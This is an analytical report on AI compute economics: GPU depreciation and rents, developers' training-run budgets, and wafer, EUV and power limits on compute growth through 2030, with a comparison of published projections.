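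Running costs set the lower limit. Epoch AI puts a typical AI chip's power draw at around 1,000 watts, so at the example's electricity price, power and cooling cost about $0.10 an hour. An owner with space and power to spare will keep an H100 running as long as it earns comfortably more than that. At a site that has run out of power, old chips are worth less because newer chips would use the same electricity more productively, but they would still have value until the owner could get replacements.

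Replacements are also becoming more expensive. Nvidia listed its RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, at $16,000 in its US store, up from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The founder of CloudPe, an Indian cloud company that bought many of its GPUs before prices rose, expects GPU rents in India to rise 15–20% over the next 12 to 18 months. Cloud companies that bought early can charge less than their rivals or keep the difference as profit.

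More efficient models may also support rents for older chips. If better software lets an H100 answer more requests, each hour on it is worth more, and cheaper answers may attract enough new use to keep older chips busy. *Какая амортизация GPU?* offers this explanation, but the rent data can't distinguish it from a shortage of new chips.

The useful life to assume in a cost estimate depends on how the chip is used. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. A buyer who receives the chip a year after its release has less time to use it for frontier training. The chip can still run finished models afterwards, so a six-year life may be reasonable for the whole investment. In a16z's data, rents were 9% to 143% higher than a steady loss of value over six years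 would predict.

That evidence comes from a year of severe shortage. If supply catches up before 2030, rents on old chips could fall quickly, and owners who assumed a six-year life would have assigned too little of the chips' cost to training runs in 2026 and 2027. Four years is a reasonable middle assumption for training hardware, though a cautious buyer might use three.

### The run in a developer's budget

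The final run, which produces the released model, accounts for only a small part of a developer's spending on research and development (R&D) computing. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on R&D computing at three companies.

**Final training runs as a share of R&D computing**

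| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The shares are also based on spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

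At these shares, a developer that spends $171 million on a final run would spend between $760 million and $1.8 billion on total R&D computing. An estimate of the cost of developing a model should use this total, not just the cost of the final run. A competitor that already knows which methods work could need less experimentation, though MiniMax's higher share is only weak evidence of this.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and running its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If that split holds and final training runs still take 9.6% of R&D computing, OpenAI would spend about $2.4 billion on them in 2026. That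 would pay for 14 runs like the example at the owner's cost, but fewer at the prices OpenAI's cloud providers charge.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, citing the Financial Times, reports that about a quarter of Anthropic's capacity serves paying customers and the rest goes to research and training. If spending follows the same split, research and training cost about $7.5 billion in those three months.

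Competing uses for a developer's chips, as well as its budget, limit the size of a training run. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported You's estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year, and You thought it would be irresponsible to tie up around half of them for three months. The MI455X is about ten times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so the same run now needs fewer than a tenth as many chips. A new generation of chips can therefore allow a run that was previously too disruptive, even for a developer that could afford it.

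### Growth in training costs

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Dividing one by the other gives the implied growth in training per dollar:

5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43, or 43% a year

This is close to the 49% a year that Epoch AI finds for chips sold since 2023. The two figures measure different things, because training per dollar also depends on utilisation and the precision developers choose.

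If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year and performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, costs will grow 3.7-fold a year. If performance per dollar improves only 1.2-fold a year, costs will grow 4.2-fold a year and, after four years, will be 60% higher than in the first case. By comparison, a 2.2% cost increase from more expensive wafers equals about six days of growth at 3.5-fold a year.

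Developers' computing budgets have been growing at similar rates. Spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's You. A training cost that grows 3.5-fold a year would therefore take a slowly rising share of OpenAI's computing budget and a falling share of Anthropic's.

The fivefold growth in run sizes is the weakest part of this comparison. Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, and GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. Analysts have had to infer the size of most recent runs from a developer's chips, prices and model performance.

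### When the run is smaller than expected

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of those inferences were too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the computing needed to train Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the 10^26 figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

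Cost is proportional to the number of operations, so an analyst who assumed 3 × 10^26 for a model that used 10^26 would overstate its cost threefold. Only the choice of precision has a larger effect in the sensitivity table. On the example's chips, 10^26 operations would cost $17 million at 8 bits and $69 million at 16 bits. Even on H100s rented at October's transaction price, at 16 bits and 35% utilisation, the same number of operations would cost about $220 million, which is 3% of the $7.5 billion that Anthropic may have spent on research and training in one quarter.

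The disclosure means that an outsider can't work out the size of a training run by taking a fixed share of a developer's budget. Anthropic attributes much of the recent improvement in its models to better algorithms, and finding those takes many experiments whose cost is not counted in any final run. The disclosure doesn't contradict McCandlish's statement that computing power is an important foundation for AI research, which the company's spending supports.

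The statement also covers only most of the year's Claude models, so some runs could have been larger. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest models exceeded 10^26 operations. Nesov had earlier guessed that one family of Claude models used 3 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov considered a run with a quarter as many operations but only halved the chip guess, to 25,000 H100s, partly because Anthropic may have trained at 16 bits. An H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so a quarter of the operations would still need half the chips.

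Nesov now guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model will take 1.5 × 10^27 16-bit operations to train. On the chips in the example, that run would cost about $1 billion, six times as much as the 8-bit run, though it uses only 50% more operations.

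## Checking compute projections for 2027 to 2030 against supply and spending

Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Sustaining that rate for four more years would require annual spending on AI chips to rise eightfold if performance per dollar improves quickly, or nineteenfold if it improves slowly. Chip factories may not be able to supply that much, because the lithography machines likely to exist by 2030 could support growth of roughly 1.9- to 2.2-fold a year, depending on how much of their time goes to AI. The price of a 2nm wafer has little effect on either the spending limit or the supply limit.

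### How much spending the trend requires

The computing power sold in a year is the money spent multiplied by what each dollar buys, so the growth rates multiply too:

growth in compute sold = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Recent figures are consistent with each other. Capital spending at the largest cloud companies has been rising about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5. The next table applies the three growth rates from the 2030 scenarios. Chip spending starts from $240 billion, the annualized rate for the last quarter of 2025. Total AI investment, which includes buildings and power equipment, starts from the roughly $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

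**Spending needed for compute sales to grow 2.5-fold a year**

| Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in spending | Multiple after four years | Chips | All AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold | 1.7-fold | 7.9 | $1.9 trillion | $7.9 trillion |
| 1.35-fold | 1.9-fold | 11.8 | $2.8 trillion | $11.8 trillion |
| 1.2-fold | 2.1-fold | 18.8 | $4.5 trillion | $18.8 trillion |

The slowest scenario requires $2.6 trillion (138%) more chip spending a year than the fastest. A higher wafer price could explain very little of that difference, because an increase from $20,000 to $45,000 per wafer raises the price of a chip like Rubin, and therefore the required spending, by at most about 11%.

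The last column is rougher because it assumes that whole data centres improve as quickly as chips, and Rubin's rack did not improve as quickly as its chips. The column is still a useful test of plausibility. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of world output, so the column's totals run from about 7% to 17% of current world output. Epoch AI doubts that such growth is possible unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

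### Whether buyers can keep paying

The four biggest spenders will invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on 2025, according to Tomales Bay Capital's investment memo *The Compute Arms Race* (2026). That pace can sustain 2.5-fold growth in compute only if performance per dollar keeps improving at close to the fastest rate. At 70% annual growth, the four companies would spend $2.1 trillion in 2028. Epoch AI reports that their investment already takes up most of their operating profits. Unless profits grow nearly as fast as spending, the companies will have to borrow much more or raise money from shareholders.

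Some of this spending pays for capacity that will come into use in later years. Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a large part of Google's $180 billion budget for 2026 goes on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029 and on data centres for 2027. A pause in investment would therefore take a year or more to fully affect the amount of compute running. For the same reason, dividing one year's investment by that year's chip sales overstates the cost of compute while investment is rising.

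In autumn 2026, investors became less willing to assume that the growth would continue. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). But Cliff Hou, a senior vice-president at TSMC, said on 23 November that customers had not changed their AI orders (Faisal, *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged*, 2026). Hou has an interest in reassuring investors, and because customers place orders months ahead, his statement is better evidence about 2027 than about 2029.

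Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would probably cut back first because they carry far more debt relative to earnings than the technology giants. Four listed neoclouds have net debt of about 7.5 times their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 0.1 times for six large technology companies, according to 东方财富网's *台积电调整产能分配机制* (2026). If lenders retreat only from neoclouds, larger companies may buy the chips that neoclouds would have bought. Total chip sales would fall only if the giants cut back too.

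### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Supply forecasts usually count gigawatts of power. Converting them into computing power requires an assumption about efficiency:

H100-equivalents = power ÷ power per H100-equivalent

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts into 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a worldwide estimate of about 0.7 kilowatts. New chips need much less power for the same performance. By Nvidia's figures, a gigawatt supports 400,000 Rubin GPUs, each with 8.8 times the H100's performance measured by TPP, or about 0.28 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

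**Computing power per gigawatt**

| Hardware | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Millions of H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips, end of 2024 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Dean's forecast for 2027 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Rubin | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| New chip in 2030, 2.3 times as efficient as Rubin | 0.12 | 8 |

The last row uses the efficiency gain that TSMC expects from N3P to A12. A forecaster can use 8 million per gigawatt for chips made in 2030. Rubin's 3.5 million is a cautious average for all chips running that year, since many older ones will still be in service.

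### Why wafers were plentiful in 2025 and scarce in 2026

The four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, but over 90% of its HBM and CoWoS packaging, according to Epoch AI. The shares differ because TSMC's 3nm to 5nm lines also make huge numbers of chips for phones and PCs, while almost nobody except AI chip designers buys HBM or CoWoS. When demand for AI chips rose sharply, designers could take over some logic capacity from other products, but suppliers had to build most of the HBM and packaging capacity new.

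AI chips also use more wafers for packaging than for logic. AI used about 400,000 of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers supplied for 2025's chips, and over 540,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity, out of about 600,000. Each accelerator's interposer must be large enough to hold all its logic dies and memory stacks, so fewer interposers than logic dies fit on a wafer.

The 12% estimate of AI's share depends partly on the assumed wafer price, because Epoch AI estimates TSMC's output by dividing its revenue by that price. If the true price was 20% higher than assumed, TSMC made fewer wafers than estimated and AI's share was about 14%.

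No one has published the same shares for 2026, but several signs point to a large shift. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* that TSMC was making up to 175,000 3nm wafers a month by June and still could not meet AI demand. By September, 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS were all in short supply, and Nvidia and Apple dominated the allocation, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Amazon had also gained 3nm capacity for its own chips.

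Dean estimated that AI chips made up no more than 3% of TSMC's 5nm and 3nm production in 2023. Growth from 3% to 12% in two years is a doubling each year, and at that rate the share would reach 24% in 2026 and 48% in 2027. SemiAnalysis's forecasts also suggest rapid growth, with Nvidia alone taking about 70% of 3nm capacity in 2027. At June's rate of production, that share would be nearly 1.5 million wafers a year, or 44% of the entire advanced logic supply for 2025.

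Dean expected wafer supply to limit AI chip production only after 2027, because Dean estimated that AI would need at most 40% of capacity by then. That estimate may turn out about right, but the shortage came earlier than expected. Dean had assumed some idle capacity, and in 2026 there was none. According to Patel, little more capacity can be moved from phones and PCs to AI chips.

### What packaging, memory and 2nm lines can add

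Chip production gives a second way to break down the growth in compute:

growth in compute sold = growth in silicon produced × growth in performance per unit of silicon

TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew about 1.9-fold in a year, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Multiplying this by Dean's 1.35-fold annual gain in performance per unit of silicon again gives growth in total compute of about 2.5-fold a year. Dean forecast about 2.2-fold, having assumed that packaging and HBM would each grow 1.65-fold a year because manufacturing would become more difficult.

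Patel considers packaging the easier problem, because it is simpler than making chips and suppliers can expand it sooner. Memory is harder, because new factories take two to three years to build. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 3nm wafers, 6,000 5nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.

55,000 wafers seems high if it covers only GPUs. If each GPU has two 800 mm² dies, with a 60% die yield and an 80% packaging yield, 400,000 GPUs would need about 26,000 wafers. The rest presumably go to the processors, switches and network chips around them, most of which Nvidia is also moving to 3nm. A forecaster who counts only GPU dies could overestimate the number of GPUs TSMC's wafers can support by a factor of two.

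TSMC reportedly plans to expand 2nm and A16 capacity by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Starting from the 60,000 wafers a month planned for 2026, capacity would reach 102,000 in 2027 and 173,000 in 2028, which is about what its 3nm lines produced in June 2026. In October TSMC expected to more than double capacity in 2027, so it may reach these levels sooner. If half of the 2028 output went to AI systems that needed as many wafers per gigawatt as Rubin systems, it would be enough for about 19 gigawatts of them.

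But phone chips have priority for much of the early 2nm output, and Nvidia's first 2nm-class chips are not due until the second half of 2028, so total compute in 2027 and 2028 will depend mainly on 3nm wafers, HBM and packaging. Growth in 2nm capacity matters most for 2029 and 2030.

### EUV machines as a ceiling for 2030

Patel expects ASML's EUV machines to be the main constraint by 2028 or 2029, based on how many EUV passes each gigawatt of chips needs. A gigawatt takes 55,000 3nm wafers, and each wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to 2 million. One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year, so making a gigawatt of chips each year takes about 3.5 machines.

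Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV lithography machines. ASML can build about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, which would bring the total to around 700. If all of them were used only for AI chips, they could produce enough for 200 gigawatts of Rubin-type systems a year. According to TechSpot, ASML says it cannot meet demand through 2028.

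AI's share of EUV passes is much less certain. According to *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026), the energy data firm Enverus expects it to rise from 20–25% in 2025 to only about 30% in 2030, mostly on newly installed machines. Other forecasters assume a share of up to half.

To compare these shares with the sales trend, suppose new processes increase the computing power from each wafer 2.2-fold by 2030. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so sales that year were about 13 million. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 33 million in 2026 and 1.3 billion in 2030.

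**Compute sales that 700 EUV machines could support in 2030**

| AI's share of EUV capacity | H100-equivalents sold in 2030 | Growth per year from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 460 million | 1.9-fold |
| 50% | 770 million | 2.2-fold |
| 84% | 1.3 billion | 2.5-fold |

Continuing the recent trend would take 84% of the world's EUV capacity, leaving 16% for phones, PCs and all other chips. Even the lower rows rest on the optimistic assumption that most AI chips will be on A12 by 2030. If A16 is still the best process available for them, the gain per wafer would be about 1.6-fold, and a 30% share of EUV capacity would support growth of only 1.8-fold a year. On the other hand, Patel leaves out future improvements in the speed of EUV machines, and better chip designs could get more computing power out of the same wafers.

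When supply limits compute growth, the spending identity also means that faster growth in spending slows gains in performance per dollar. If buyers raise their spending 1.7-fold a year while factories can deliver only 1.9-fold more compute, performance per dollar rises by only 12% a year. This holds however cheap the chips are to make, because sellers keep the difference as profit. A forecast that combines a supply ceiling with rapid gains in performance per dollar therefore implies slower growth in spending. For example, if compute grows 1.9-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold, spending must grow about 1.4-fold.

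### Whether electricity runs out first

Forecasters disagree about whether power or chip manufacturing will limit the largest training runs first. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI expected that power would. Patel expects the opposite in the US because data centres take less time to build than chip factories, and Amazon has completed some in eight months. In Epoch AI's more recent data, gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build. Tomales Bay Capital reports waits of more than three years for electrical transformers.

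The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, while use by AI-focused sites triples. That is an average of 108 gigawatts over the year for all data centres. Projections of 300 gigawatts or more for AI alone are incompatible with that figure, even if data centres run well below full capacity.

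The IEA's projection may be too low. Patel expects the US to add about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, and at that rate it would add about 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. But a forecaster who expects several hundred gigawatts should be able to name the turbines, grid connections and transformers that will supply them, because chips add no working compute without power.

### Why access to wafers can matter more than their price

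With the same yields as before, a $30,000 wafer provides enough dies for about 15 working accelerators. If each sells for $55,000 and has a component cost of $15,400, the wafer supports about $608,000 of gross profit. A designer who can't get the wafer loses all of that profit, whereas a 10% rise in the wafer's price reduces it by $3,000, or 0.5%.

According to Patel, Nvidia secured its supply by placing orders it could not cancel before Google and Amazon had recognised how much they would need. When Google asked for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. Patel pieced this account together from supply-chain data, so the details are uncertain, but it would explain why Google still buys many Nvidia GPUs although its own TPUs are cheaper for it. TSMC also prefers to give capacity to processors for ordinary servers, because it expects steadier demand for them.

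A customer's finances can still affect whether it gets wafers. TSMC reportedly sets a credit limit for each customer based on the customer's balance sheet, past losses and prospects. Customers must pay cash for orders above their limit, and some have to pay in advance to reserve capacity. Faisal notes that TSMC has not confirmed this policy, but 东方财富网 reports that the company held NT$234 billion (about $7 billion) in advance payments at the end of June. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has also told investors that the company checks customers' finances and power supplies, sends staff to inspect US data centres, and generally does not let customers resell their capacity.

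A designer that orders 10,000 wafers at $30,000 each owes $300 million when the wafers are finished but gets paid only after packaging and delivery. Epoch AI puts the time from making the dies to shipment at about 16 weeks. At 8% interest, financing the wafers for that long adds $7.4 million, or 2.5%, to their cost. A large company would hardly notice the added cost, but a smaller one with a $200 million credit limit would need to find another $100 million in cash or give up a third of the order.

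This is already a problem for the Taiwanese firms that help design custom AI chips. MediaTek, GUC and Alchip have all been raising money through convertible bonds, new shares or bank loans. Unless their customers help with the financing, tighter credit could shift wafers towards Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, even if every designer pays the same price per wafer. That would affect performance per dollar more than a price rise would, because custom chips avoid most of Nvidia's margin.

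### The projections side by side

In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Dean's forecast supports, 100 million H100-equivalents are available by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that compute growth was mostly on pace. The stock may be slightly ahead, since Dean expected 18 million at the end of 2025 and Epoch AI estimates that 20 million had been sold by then. At the recent growth rate, cumulative sales would reach about 137 million by the end of 2027. Chips take time to install, so about 108 million would be running if the delay were one quarter, and 86 million if it were two.

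Longer-range projections have come down. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected 435 gigawatts in 2030. Its later figure was 300 gigawatts, according to an early draft of the Europe 2031 forecast. Europe 2031's final *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects about 370 gigawatts in 2031. In that forecast, annual growth slows from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because EUV machines limit it.

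**Projections of AI compute and the largest training runs**

| Projection | Made in | Figure | H100-equivalents | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Total stock, end of 2027 | 100 million | Chip output grows 1.65-fold a year, efficiency 1.35-fold |
| AI Futures Project, older | 2025 | 435 GW in 2030 | 1.5 billion | Growth slows only moderately |
| AI Futures Project, later | 2026 | 300 GW in 2030 | 1.1 billion | Supply bottlenecks slow growth |
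| Europe 2031 | 2026 | 370 GW in 2031 | 1.3 billion | Growth falls to 1.25-fold a year |
| Enverus | 2026 | 18–35 GW of chips made in 2030 | 140–280 million a year | AI gets about 30% of EUV passes |
| Recent trend continued | | Total sold by end of 2030 | 2.2 billion | Spending, factories and power all keep up |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 | 37 million for 90 days | Power is the first limit |

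Enverus's figure is smaller partly because it covers one year's production, while most of the others cover everything in service. Enverus also probably counts only the power of the chips themselves, not of the whole data centre. It puts chip production in 2023 at about 1.2 gigawatts, but Dean's estimate of 2 million H100-equivalents for that year works out at 2.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Doubling Enverus's range to correct for this gives 36–70 gigawatts, a range that includes 60 gigawatts, which is 30% of Patel's ceiling.

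The AI Futures Project's 300 gigawatts would require much more. Europe 2031 puts capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so the world would have to add 270 gigawatts in five years. If additions started at 20 gigawatts in 2026, they would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year and reach roughly 100 gigawatts in 2030, half of Patel's ceiling. Europe 2031 also assumes a 50% share for AI. Its starting figure of 30 gigawatts looks high, because 20 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts each would need only 22 gigawatts.

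At the low end, CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* projects 80 to 160 million H100-equivalents by 2030, using 40 to 90 gigawatts and costing $2 trillion. Given recent sales, the chip projection looks too low, since the world could pass the middle of that range in 2027 or 2028. The power projection is more plausible, but Rubin-class chips would provide nearly twice as much computing for the same power.

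Together, the supply figures support an estimate between Enverus's range and the AI Futures Project's later estimate. The central forecast is that sales roughly double each year from 2026 to 2030, which would bring cumulative sales to about 1 billion H100-equivalents. Limited power could keep the number in operation well below that. The trend of 2.5-fold annual growth is still a reasonable guide for 2027, for which much of the money and capacity is already committed, but not for 2030.

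### Where performance per dollar and 2nm prices enter

*AI 2027* builds its total of 100 million from wafers, packaging and memory, then works out what the chips cost. Even a large error in performance per dollar would therefore change that total only if buyers ran out of money. The price of 2nm wafers has almost no effect, because the chips in Dean's forecast use TSMC's 5nm and 3nm process families. Spending has exceeded the forecast. Dean expected $600 billion for AI data centres in 2026, while Epoch AI puts all AI investment at nearly $1 trillion.

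Europe 2031, Enverus and the AI Futures Project's later forecast also depend on volume. The performance of a 2nm chip matters to them when someone converts gigawatts into computing power, and its price matters only through demand. But performance per dollar does determine whether anyone can afford the result:

cost per gigawatt = H100-equivalents per gigawatt ÷ H100-equivalents per dollar

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems costs about $50 billion. More efficient chips can raise the cost per gigawatt, because the buyer needs more computing power to use the same amount of electricity. If energy efficiency improves 2.3-fold by 2030, a gigawatt would cost $55 billion in the slow scenario for performance per dollar, $35 billion in the middle one and $23 billion in the fast one. Adding 100 gigawatts in 2030 would therefore cost between $2.3 trillion and $5.5 trillion.

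Projections that extrapolate from past spending depend directly on performance per dollar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the cost of the largest AI supercomputer doubled every year while its performance doubled every nine months. If both trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will have about 2 million chips and $200 billion of hardware. If performance per dollar improves more slowly, $200 billion will buy a slower machine.

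### The largest training run

Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10^29 operations for a training run is an estimate of what is technically possible. On Rubin chips at 8-bit precision and 35% utilisation, the run would need about 4.2 million GPUs for 90 days and draw 10.5 gigawatts. That is within the range of 4 to 16 gigawatts given in Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. If the run used 2 million chips, the number in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, each would have to be 2.1 times as fast as Rubin to finish in the same time. That speed is achievable by 2030 in most of the scenarios for new chips.

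No single planned site is close to large enough for the run. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, a tenth of what the run needs, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in May 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power*. The developer would have to link several sites or build a much larger one. Total supply is less of an obstacle, because the run would use about 3.5% of a world stock of 1.1 billion H100-equivalents, not much more than the largest data centre's share of today's stock.

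Chip supply has improved since Epoch AI made this projection. It estimated that if chips were the only limit, a run could reach 9 × 10^29 operations, based on 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 to 400 million. Even at the lower of the supply-limited growth rates, supply would exceed 400 million by 2030. Power therefore looks even more likely to be the limit on a single run.

Demand may fall short of both. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. According to Anthropic's Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. Going from 10^26 to 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030 would take a 2,000-fold increase, or 6.7-fold a year, compared with Epoch AI's trend of 5-fold a year for frontier training.

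Leading developers have so far increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 15–20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as total supply.

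The cost of the run depends much more on performance per dollar than on wafer prices. At the MI455X's all-in cost of $171 million per 10^27 operations, the run would cost $34 billion in 2026. By 2030 that would fall to about $16 billion in the slow scenario, $10 billion in the middle one and $7 billion in the fast one. A company that already spends $50 billion a year on computing could fit any of these sums into its budget, if it can get the chips and the power.
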